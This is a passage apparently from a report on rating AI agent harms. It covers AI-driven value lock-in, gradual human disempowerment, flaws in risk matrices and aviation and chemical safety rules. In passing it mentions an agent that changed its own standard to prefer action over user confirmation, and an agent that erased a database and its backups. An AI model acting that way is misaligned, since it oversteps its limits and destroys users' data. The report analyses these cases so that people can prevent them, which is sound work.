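Contingency is the factor most open to abuse, because any developer can say that a competitor would have done the same. If two developers each expect the other to impose a closed format, both will score contingency near zero, and customers will end up with the closed format though neither company ranked it. For harms that several companies could cause, a team should first calculate the total with contingency set to 1, and use the lower figure only to decide what it can achieve alone. MacAskill and colleagues describe the framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods may suit some situations better.

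### How AI could strengthen lock-in

*AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most far-reaching claim. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever mental work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years or more.

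Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors read the founding rules differently. Software can be copied exactly and each copy checked against the original, so an institution run by such software would lose one of the main ways past institutions changed. This argument is about what is possible, and gives little evidence about whether anybody will do it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weak points of his case that this century may be the most important in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

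#### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a feedback loop that could already be operating, in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and learn from people again. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Everybody makes their own noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂.

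People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident, the AI learns that confidence, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle multiplies the confidence gained from double counting by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that if this factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer, and new measurements no longer correct it.

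In a group of 100 people, the number is 0.81 when both weights are 0.09, and the group finds the truth. Raising both weights to 0.11 brings the number to 1.21, and the group never finds it. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each voice less weight as the group grows, which makes the low threshold less alarming for a system with millions of users. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

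They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each holding an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. But the copies had instructions to trust the authority and received no new facts, so the simulation shows convergence but doesn't test whether evidence could have reversed it.

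The third part used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall, and fall faster each time ChatGPT moves to a version trained on newer human data.

The results were mixed. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. At all three version changes with enough data, the trend in the main measure turned downward. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant.

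Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some tasks, so people use it for a narrower range of things. Less variety is also a much weaker finding than lock-in, which would require people to keep their beliefs when they meet good evidence against them. The study justifies including an entry and a measurement in a register, but it does not provide a yearly chance of exit.

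#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, that reason would weaken, and citizens would have less power to demand their influence back. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination and regulation as well as research.

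*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It objects that such accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a fair objection to a forecast for the whole of society, which has to explain why nobody stops the process at any stage.

The assumption matters less for a single entry in a register. A firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers stays dependent on its agent even if AI never improves again. Designers need to identify a feedback loop that works with the agent they are about to release, and both sides of this debate leave that to be done case by case. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers an argument about incentives and not measurements, so it helps a team find entries more than rate them.

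### Firm or revisable values for an agent

The designers' choice of goals and values can itself create lock-in. Suppose the company behind the essay-marking agent decides that clear structure matters more than originality. It can fix this priority so that no teacher, conversation or later update changes it, or it can let the agent adjust to what users seem to want.

Firm values protect against drift. The agent that saved a note that its user preferred action over confirmation had changed its own standards because of one conversation about one file. An agent that keeps learning from approval could also join the kind of loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. And people can plan around fixed criteria, as a pupil does when preparing for an exam.

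But a firmly held value preserves the mistakes of the people who chose it as well as their good judgement. The company may be wrong about originality, or its view may suit today's pupils but not those in 2040. By then, teachers will have trained on the criteria and textbooks will follow them.

Which danger is greater depends on rates that a team can at least discuss. Suppose a wrong value does 1 unit of harm a year for 20 years, and there is a 10% chance that the company's first choice is wrong. If the value is firm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. If it is revisable, people correct a mistake after two years, but there is also a 2% chance each year that a good value drifts into a bad one, which again takes two years to correct. The expected harm is then about 1 unit, so a revisable value is better unless the chance of drift reaches about 5% a year.

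The answer also reverses if the error is hidden. If people need ten years to notice and correct a bad value, the loss is nearly 4 with the revisable agent and still 2 with the firm agent, because drift does far more damage than the initial mistake.

A compromise is to let only some people change the agent's values. A named group of teachers and examiners could review the marking criteria every two years and replace them, while the agent and its users could not change them. This removes most of the drift and keeps a way to correct mistakes. However, whoever controls the review controls every copy of the agent. A company under commercial pressure, or a government that wants schools to teach its own views, could use the review to make the values worse. There is therefore a good case for making a few limits hard for even the developer to change, such as a rule that the agent must not deceive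 pupils about how it marks them.

### Can anyone forecast persistence?

In Arthur's model, small accidents decide which product wins, which gives sceptics a strong argument. Nobody in 1881 could have known that a keyboard on 5,000 machines would still be in use 145 years later. An institution can also last while its effect fades. MacAskill's example is ScotsCare, a charity for Scots in London, founded when they were poor and faced discrimination. It still operates, though the original reason for it has largely gone.

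A register that ranks harms by expected duration will put first whichever ones someone can imagine lasting longest. Suppose a team thinks the yearly chance of exit is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The expected duration is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, which is 505 years. Nearly all of that comes from the 0.1% figure, for which the team has the least evidence.

The chance that the state still holds after ten years varies much less. It is 35% in one case and 99% in the other, which averages to 67%. If the team had assumed a 5% yearly chance of exit, it would have got 60%. For most products, then, a team can rate lock-in over ten years and check actual exits each year, without making estimates for later centuries. Under this rule, a state lasting 100 years and one lasting a million get almost the same rating. A company whose systems might one day run institutions of the kind that Finnveden,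 Riedel and Shulman describe should list those entries separately, because ignoring that difference would be a serious omission.

### Lock-in that people want

Some arrangements should be hard to change. Everyone benefits from a fixed rule about which side of the road to drive on, even though it matters little which side it is. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity, and its drafters had good reason to put that protection beyond the reach of a future majority. A register that treated all persistence as harm would count such protections as harms. Lock-in should therefore raise the priority only of things the team already considers harmful.

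People who entrench bad values also believe they are protecting good ones. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amending that clause until then. Slaveholders saw this as protecting their property.

One test is whether an entrenched arrangement leaves people able to discover and correct mistakes, including mistakes about the arrangement itself. Free speech and regular elections pass this test. The essay-marking agent would fail it if pupils who learned to argue in its one approved style became less able to criticise that style. The test does not settle every case. A right to privacy, for example, can make some abuses harder to discover but is still worth protecting. But the test gives a team a reason to rank an agent's effects on courts, schools and the press above equally persistent effects on file formats.

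## How a risk matrix ranks harms and where it misranks them

Once a team has rated the harms, it needs a rule for ranking them. The usual choice is a risk matrix, a grid with a priority assigned in advance to each pair of likelihood and severity categories. The team looks up each harm's priority in the grid.

### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes should rate the hazards of aircraft, weapons and other systems. An earlier edition encouraged many other organisations to adopt risk matrices, according to Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of the method. The department amended the 2012 text in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a working group had since listed 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.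 In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still based its rules for a large test centre on the amended standard.

The 2012 matrix has four severity categories and five probability levels:

| Probability | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
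| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The percentages are examples from an appendix, and a programme can use other figures if it writes them down. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist.

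Financial loss is only one of the criteria for a severity category. A harm is also catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability or irreversible environmental damage, while similar but reversible environmental damage is only critical. The categories therefore partly reflect irreversibility. They reflect breadth very little, since one death and a thousand deaths are both catastrophic, and the matrix doesn't include detectability or lock-in at all.

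The priority determines who must accept the risk before anybody is exposed to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the armed service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, an official at the next level down accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager can accept Medium and Low ones. Only High and Serious risks also require a user representative's formal agreement before anyone accepts them.

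The matrix rates a catastrophic but improbable harm as Medium. Suppose an agent that summarises patient records has less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving out an allergy and causing a death. The programme manager could accept that risk without the users' formal agreement. A formatting fault that costs $100 and affects half of all customers is also Medium, so the matrix gives no reason to fix either one first. The Air Force test centre combines the standard's Medium and Low into a single Low category, so it would rate the fatal omission as Low. A squadron commander or director can accept a Low risk, and staff normally review it every three years.

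The Department of the Air Force also requires analysts to state the period or number of uses behind each probability, and that choice can change a harm's priority. If the chance of a fatal omission is 5 in 10 million per summary, a team that rates a single summary will call the harm Improbable. But if hospitals produce 10 million summaries a year, about five patients will die each year, and a team that rates the whole service will call the harm Frequent and give it High priority. AI developers can easily underrate harms by rating a single use, because they often measure failures per request.

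Under another of the test centre's rules, a major safeguard that depends on a person can't bring a probability below Occasional, because the centre puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.1% and 10%. This would affect many agents. If only a user's approval could stop an agent from causing a catastrophic loss, the risk would remain High.

#### A separate matrix for software

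The Department of Defense doesn't rely on this matrix alone for software, because the probability of a software failure is very hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. The standard has a second matrix that replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The highest level covers software that acts on its own, with no opportunity for anyone to detect a problem and intervene. Lower levels cover software that leaves time to intervene, software whose commands somebody else must complete, and software that only informs a decision.

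The resulting index sets how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They can skip the design and code analysis if the software only informs the decision. The standard states that this index is not a measure of risk. But it has an advantage for hidden harms, because a team cannot lower it by guessing that a failure is unlikely. Agent designers usually know how much control they have given an agent long before they know how often it fails.

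### Cox's conditions

Cox asked whether the priorities in a risk matrix can agree with expected loss, which is probability multiplied by consequence. He put probability and consequence on scales from 0 to 1 and proposed three conditions for a matrix to meet. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains these conditions with diagrams.

- Weak consistency: every harm in the top category has a larger expected loss than every harm in the bottom category.
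- Betweenness: if probability and consequence both rise gradually, a harm can't jump from the bottom category to the top without passing through a middle one.
- Consistent colouring: cells that cover similar expected losses have the same priority, at least in the top and bottom categories.

No risk matrix can satisfy the last condition for every category, because harms with the same expected loss lie on a curve, and a curve can't follow the edges of square cells.

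These mild conditions rule out most patterns. For example, a top-priority cell can't share an edge with a bottom-priority cell. Suppose both cells cover probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67, with the top-priority cell covering consequences above 0.67 and the bottom-priority cell covering those just below. A harm with a consequence of 0.7 and a probability of 0.35 would be in the top category with an expected loss of 0.25, which is less than the 0.39 expected from a bottom-category harm with a consequence of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65.

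A three-by-three matrix with equal categories and three priorities can have only one pattern:

| Probability | Consequence 0 to 0.33 | Consequence 0.33 to 0.67 | Consequence 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | Low | Medium | High |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 0 to 0.33 | Low | Low | Low |

In this pattern, harms that are both the most severe and the least likely are Low because the bottom row includes probabilities close to zero, where even the largest consequence has a tiny expected loss.

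MIL-STD-882E rates the same harms Medium, and we can't tell from expected loss alone which rating is right. Cox's scale caps consequences at 1, but the standard's catastrophic category has no upper limit. At a probability of one in two million, a $10 million loss has an expected value of $5, while a $100 billion loss has an expected value of $50,000, which is higher than that of some High entries. Safety engineers have special rules for such harms, partly because one cell covers so wide a range.

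### Range compression

Even a matrix that follows the permitted pattern reliably ranks few pairs of harms. If harms are spread evenly over the three-by-three grid and a team picks two at random, there is about a 12% chance that one is High and the other Low, which is the only case where the order is guaranteed to be right. In 43% of cases, both harms have the same priority, and in the remaining 44% they are one step apart and may be in the wrong order. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs.

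He called the underlying problem range compression, which means that very different risks get the same rating. In MIL-STD-882E, eight of the twenty cells are Medium. A $200,000 loss with a chance of one in two million is rated Medium, with an expected loss of 10 cents. A $90,000 loss with a 90% chance is also rated Medium, with an expected loss of $81,000.

A team can trust the standard to separate its worst entries from its mildest, but the standard is much less useful for ordering those in between. With the appendix's figures, every High entry has an expected money loss of at least $10,000 and every Low entry has one below $1,000, so the standard meets the condition of weak consistency for money.

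### A register ranked backwards

A matrix can also do worse than chance. Cox gave a simple example with two categories on each axis, divided at 0.5. A harm is High if both ratings are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. In his example, more serious harms are less likely, and probability always equals 0.75 minus consequence. If a consequence of 1 stands for a loss of $1 million, some of the entries are:

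| Loss | Probability | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 70% | Medium | $35,000 |
| $200,000 | 55% | Medium | $110,000 |
| $300,000 | 45% | Low | $135,000 |
| $375,000 | 37.5% | Low | $141,000 |
| $450,000 | 30% | Low | $135,000 |
| $550,000 | 20% | Medium | $110,000 |
| $700,000 | 5% | Medium | $35,000 |

Every Low entry has a larger expected loss than every Medium entry. This holds for all harms on the line, not just those in the table. With consequence *c*, the expected loss is

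$$c\,(0.75-c)$$

which is above 0.125 exactly when *c* is between 0.25 and 0.5. Those are also the values for which both ratings are below 0.5, so the matrix makes exactly these harms Low.

If the consequences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, a third of the harms are Low and the rest are Medium. In 44% of random pairs, one harm is Low and the other is Medium, and the matrix always ranks these in the wrong order. If the team tosses a coin to rank the other 56%, it will get 28% of all pairs right on average, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin for every pair.

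#### Why real registers look similar

Many risk registers contain common minor harms and rare grave ones, but few that are both common and grave. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) attribute this to people having already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. Similarly, a developer who finds in testing that an agent often deletes databases will fix it before release, but may release one that often spoils formatting. People also tend not to record harms that are both rare and trivial.

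The same reversal can happen in MIL-STD-882E. Suppose a register contains these three harms:

- The agent spoils the formatting for half of all customers, at a cost of $100 each. The priority is Medium, and the expected loss per customer is $50.
- The agent orders $90,000 of unwanted equipment for 0.9% of customers. The priority is Low, and the expected loss is $810.
- The agent leaks trade secrets worth $5 million, with a chance of one in two million per customer. The priority is Medium, and the expected loss is $2.50.

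The unwanted order has by far the largest expected loss and the lowest priority.

A register can mix these types of harm without the matrix reversing their ranking. In Cox's example, the harms in the middle have the largest expected loss. If the leak in the list above cost $5 billion instead of $5 million, its expected loss would be $2,500, and the matrix would correctly rank it above the unwanted order. A team should therefore check its middle entries rather than assume that the matrix ranks every mixed register backwards.

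### Tests of matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. They took each infection's prevalence among donors mostly from Canadian figures for 1987 to 1996, and rated its severity on a five-level scale adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The more severe infections were usually rarer (rank correlation −0.81), which is the pattern that makes reversals possible.

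The matrix nevertheless put none of the 12 infections in the wrong order, since every medium-priority infection had a larger calculated risk than every low-priority one. However, range compression was severe, with calculated risks within the low category differing by a factor of 1,000. That category included TT virus, which had the mildest severity rating, and HIV, which was there because it was so rare among donors.

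Vatanpour and colleagues found no reversal among the 12 infections, so they fitted a curve to them and used it to generate four more entries in a gap where they had no observations. Two of these had medium priority and calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, whereas TT virus had low priority and a calculated risk of 3. They concluded that the problem is real but was limited in practice in this case. This is reassuring for blood infections, but 12 entries are too few to show how often reversals happen elsewhere. The calculated risks also depend on a judgement that each severity level is ten times as bad as the one below.

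Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 petroleum engineering papers that used or recommended risk matrices. According to a summary in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers assigned colours inconsistently, and some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones. The summary also says there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges of the categories, so many engineers copy those in their company's guidelines. The review doesn't show how often these faults led to bad decisions.

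Even a correct matrix is useful only if people can understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Some participants saw risks in a matrix and others read the same information as text, and the matrix was not always easier to understand. When the categories grew by multiples, participants understood the matrix better if its labels also grew that way instead of counting 1, 2, 3. Making the cells grow in size also seemed to help a little. None of these changes affected participants' preference for making a harm less severe over making it less likely.

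The experiments tested comprehension among people online, not decisions by engineers who know the system. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and none of these three later studies tested this.

### The case for using matrices anyway

Many practitioners accept these criticisms and still use matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and makes priorities somewhat more consistent. He adds that the discussion it starts is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". For example, if a designer and a nurse put the same harm in different cells, they may find that one was thinking of a typical patient and the other of the worst case.

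Julian Talbot also objects that critics often study a poorly defined matrix separately from the information that people would put into it. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how patients take the drug. Clear definitions do remove some faults. Suppose 0.5% of customers will have an agent delete their data. In nine cases out of ten, the company restores a backup and loses $50,000, and in the tenth it loses $20 million. MIL-STD-882E allows at least three readings:

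- A rater who combines the worst loss with the chance of any deletion gets catastrophic and Occasional, which is High.
- A rater who combines the worst loss with its own chance of 0.05% gets catastrophic and Remote, which is Serious.
- A rater who considers the usual loss gets negligible and Occasional, which is Low.

Rating each one by its worst credible outcome and the probability of that outcome would make all three Serious. The Air Force test centre requires assessors to use the worst credible severity. It also requires separate ratings for harm to people, equipment, the environment and working time, because a safeguard that protects one may not protect another.

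Talbot's objection doesn't answer Cox's main point, though. The unwanted order ranked below the formatting fault even though every loss, probability and category had an exact figure. Better definitions help raters agree on which cell a harm belongs in, but they can't correct the priority somebody gave that cell.

The case for risk matrices is strongest when they are used for screening. *DoDI 5000.88* uses the priorities to decide which risks need a senior official's attention, which takes only a rough sorting. It doesn't require anyone to fix Medium risks in a particular order. Vatanpour and colleagues also recommend keeping matrices, but using them to inform decisions rather than make them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that matrices are popular when data is scarce. Data on hidden harms is usually scarce, but that is also a reason to distrust the cell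 a harm is placed in.

Screening with a risk matrix works especially poorly for thinly spread harms, because users can't add up the entries. According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no number of Low risks is equivalent to a Medium one. If an agent has 300 separate faults that each waste a few minutes, the team may accept each one without ever considering the total.

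### Repairs

#### Logarithmic axes

Levine (2012) proposed giving matrices logarithmic axes, on which each category covers the same ratio, such as a factor of ten. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log(\text{expected loss})=\log(\text{probability})+\log(\text{consequence})$$

Harms with equal expected losses then lie on a straight diagonal, so the team can give every cell on a diagonal the same priority. If each category covers a factor of ten, expected losses on one diagonal differ by at most a factor of 100. When the matrix puts two harms in the wrong order, the harm it ranks lower has at most ten times the expected loss of the other.

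MIL-STD-882E is close to this design for monetary losses, since its severity categories mostly rise by a factor of ten. But its Remote probability level covers a factor of 1,000, and its priorities don't follow the diagonals. If a team split Remote into three levels, added smaller categories at the bottom of both axes and gave each diagonal its own priority, the three harms in the earlier register would no longer be ranked backwards. The unwanted order and the formatting fault would tie above the leak. Cox's seven entries would also be ranked without reversals, though five of them would tie.

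A risk matrix with logarithmic categories can still misrank harms if its priorities don't follow the diagonals. Vatanpour and colleagues used categories that rose by factors of ten on both axes, yet two of their generated entries outranked TT virus, which was one diagonal higher than both. Priorities that followed the diagonals would have put TT virus above both.

This repair removes the large reversals and limits range compression, but harms on the same diagonal still tie. If the severity of harms in a register were inversely proportional to their likelihood, nearly all the entries would be on one or two diagonals, and the matrix would give almost no information about their order.

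#### Calculating before colouring

Vatanpour and colleagues describe a related method used by water suppliers in the Canadian province of Alberta. The suppliers assign a number to each frequency and consequence category, then multiply the two numbers to set each cell's priority. The priorities therefore always match the calculation, which probably prevents results that are worse than random. However, the ranking still depends on the numbers chosen, and if these are just ranks from 1 to 5, multiplying them introduces other errors.

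#### Harms with uncertain severity

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives weather forecasters a way to assign one warning level to a hazard, such as heavy rain, that could turn out mild or severe. For each severity level, the forecaster estimates the probability that the hazard will reach or exceed it and looks up the resulting priority in the matrix. The forecaster then issues a warning at the highest of these priorities.

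The words "at least" keep a worse fault from being ranked below a milder one. Suppose one fault in an agent has a 1.05% chance of causing a loss between $1 million and $10 million. Under MIL-STD-882E, that is critical and Probable, so the priority is High. A second fault has a 0.96% chance of a loss in that range and a 0.09% chance of a loss above $10 million. The second fault is clearly worse, because the total chance of a loss is the same but some of the losses are larger. Yet if a team rates the critical and catastrophic losses separately, both are only Serious. With Taggart and Wilke's method, the chance of at least a critical loss is 1.05% for both faults, so both are High.

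The scheme therefore removes the reward for spreading a harm over several categories and the choice between rating the typical case and the worst one. Taggart and Wilke add a way to score forecasters once the weather is known, so an agency can see whose probabilities were accurate. A developer could do the same for common faults, but for a harm expected once in a million uses, the scores would take years to become meaningful. The scheme also leaves the priority of each cell to the agency, so it doesn't by itself correct a badly coloured matrix.

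#### Faults that remain

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel doubt that such repairs are worthwhile. They think the faults are built into the structure of matrices, and recommend that engineers instead use decision analysis, which works directly with probabilities and values. Their argument has some force, because a team that can fill in a logarithmic matrix has nearly enough information to calculate expected losses. Still, people can agree much more easily that a loss is between $1 million and $10 million than on a single figure, and for many entries the range is enough.

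A repaired matrix also leaves out the cost of prevention. Suppose a High entry has an expected loss of $20,000 and would cost $30,000 to fix, while a Medium entry has an expected loss of $8,000 and would cost $500. On these figures, the team should fix only the Medium entry, though the matrix ranks the High entry first. This is one reason Cox held that people can't use a matrix's priorities to decide how to divide a budget.

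The ends of the axes are also hard to fix, because a logarithmic scale has no zero and no natural maximum, so someone must decide how far to extend it. A one-in-two-million chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $5,000, the same as a 1% chance of losing $500,000. Under MIL-STD-882E, the first risk is Medium and the second is Serious. Adding categories above $10 million could put the two level, but the larger loss's new priority would depend on telling a chance of one in two million from one in two billion, and the team will rarely have the evidence for that.

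## How safety engineering treats rare catastrophic entries

Estimates of very small probabilities are so unreliable that safety engineers have added rules to avoid dismissing very bad outcomes on the basis of a low estimate. Some ignore probability, while others set stricter limits for worse outcomes.

### Severity floors

A severity floor gives every entry above a chosen severity a minimum level of review, whatever its likelihood. MIL-STD-882E has a weak floor, since it rates any catastrophic hazard that hasn't been eliminated as at least Medium risk. The Air Force test centre removes this floor by merging Medium with Low. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, sets a floor for precautions instead of reviews. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) requires companies to follow at least recognised good practice for every significant hazard, "irrespective of specific risk estimates".

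Suppose a hospital software team sets its floor for senior review at one death. A senior reviewer must then assess the risk that an agent leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, even if the team puts the chance at one in a billion. The reviewer can still accept the risk, but only after looking at the evidence for that figure.

A floor stops a team from avoiding review by calling a death unlikely, but the team can still understate the severity by describing the harm as a "documentation error". If the floor is too low, it brings in too many entries, because almost any agent that sends messages could somehow contribute to a death. Reviewers who receive 300 such entries will stop reading them closely. It seems sensible to require a plausible chain of events before the floor applies, but not an estimate of how often that chain occurs.

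### Aviation's single-failure rule

Aircraft designers have a stricter rule. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. If one jammed valve could cause a crash, the designers must provide another way to control the flow, even if the valve almost never jams. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

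The same guidance also limits probability:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

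Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so both fail on one flight in 100 million. That averages one double failure per billion flight hours, which just meets the limit.

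The result holds only if the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures disable both channels, for example because they share a power supply, the rate rises to about one in ten million per hour, a hundred times the limit. This is one reason the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is improbable enough. The single-failure rule protects passengers when the calculation for one part is wrong.

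The rule would have helped with the PocketOS deletion. Once the agent had the access token, one wrong command was enough to erase the database and its backups. Without estimating how often this might happen, a designer could have assumed that the agent would someday send that command, looked for a safeguard that would stop it, and found that there was none.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

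Regulators of chemical plants often use a curve that engineers call an FN-curve. For each number of deaths *n*, it shows how often per year accidents kill *n* or more people. A regulator can then draw a limit line that the curve should stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, gives the general form:

$$F(n)\le\frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

*C* sets the height of the line, and α sets how steeply it falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if α = 1, and a hundred times as rare if α = 2.

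The British criterion is a single point. HSE treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this on the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, assumed that the point lies on a line with α = 1, which makes *C* 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial sites had *C* = 0.001 and α = 2. At 50 deaths, it allowed one accident in 2.5 million years, a limit 500 times as strict as the British one.

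Suppose an agent controls the valves at a chemical plant, and engineers have identified three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 5,000 years, another kills 50 and happens once in 100,000 years, and the third kills 200 and happens once in 2 million years. To get the curve, they add up the frequencies of all accidents at least as bad as each one:

| Deaths | Estimated yearly chance of at least this many | British limit | Dutch line |
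|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,750 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 200 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |

The plant is well within the British limit but is at least 20 times above the Dutch line at every point. The two lines would also lead to different priorities. The 10-death accident, the smallest, comes closest to the British limit and accounts for about three quarters of the expected deaths. By the Dutch line, the 200-death accident is about as urgent as the 10-death one, although it accounts for only 4% of expected deaths.

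The countries also used their lines differently. In Britain, the criterion marks what is intolerable. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note for Dutch local governments, explains that the Dutch line was a guide rather than a hard legal limit, so an authority could approve a plant above it if it gave reasons.

Since January 1, 2024, Dutch law has relied mainly on maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors (Post, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*, 2023). The curve had not matched how officials and residents thought about risk. Authorities no longer have to calculate it, but they must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people (NIPV, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, 2020).

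#### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

Under a steep line, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The argument for this weighting is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, while scattered deaths leave the institutions that help survivors intact. The argument against it is that every victim loses as much either way, and money spent on preventing one disaster might have prevented more deaths elsewhere.

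Regulators haven't settled whether to give large accidents extra weight. HSE's guidance noted that research had questioned doing so, and preferred to use expected deaths. The Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the Netherlands gave large death tolls extra weight in industrial safety, but counted every death equally in cost-benefit analyses of flood defences.

The better argument for using a steep line in a risk register is that a disaster often has consequences beyond the deaths it causes. The team should list and rate those consequences separately. If it also uses a steep line, it will count them twice.

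### As low as reasonably practicable

A plant that meets a limit may still have cheap improvements to make. British law therefore requires companies to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP. HSE divides risks into three regions:

- A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable.
- A chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.
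- In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, but only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

Under ALARP, the company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a second shut-off system would cut the chance of a 50-death accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 a year. Over 20 years, it would prevent 0.08 expected deaths. At £1.65 million per death, the 2008 figure in HSE's guidance, the benefit is £132,000. If the system costs £500,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The company may still have to install it, because the cost is only 3.8 times the benefit. The guidance mentions ten times as a suggested upper limit for risks close to intolerable, but notes that there is no settled rule for how the ratio should change with the risk.

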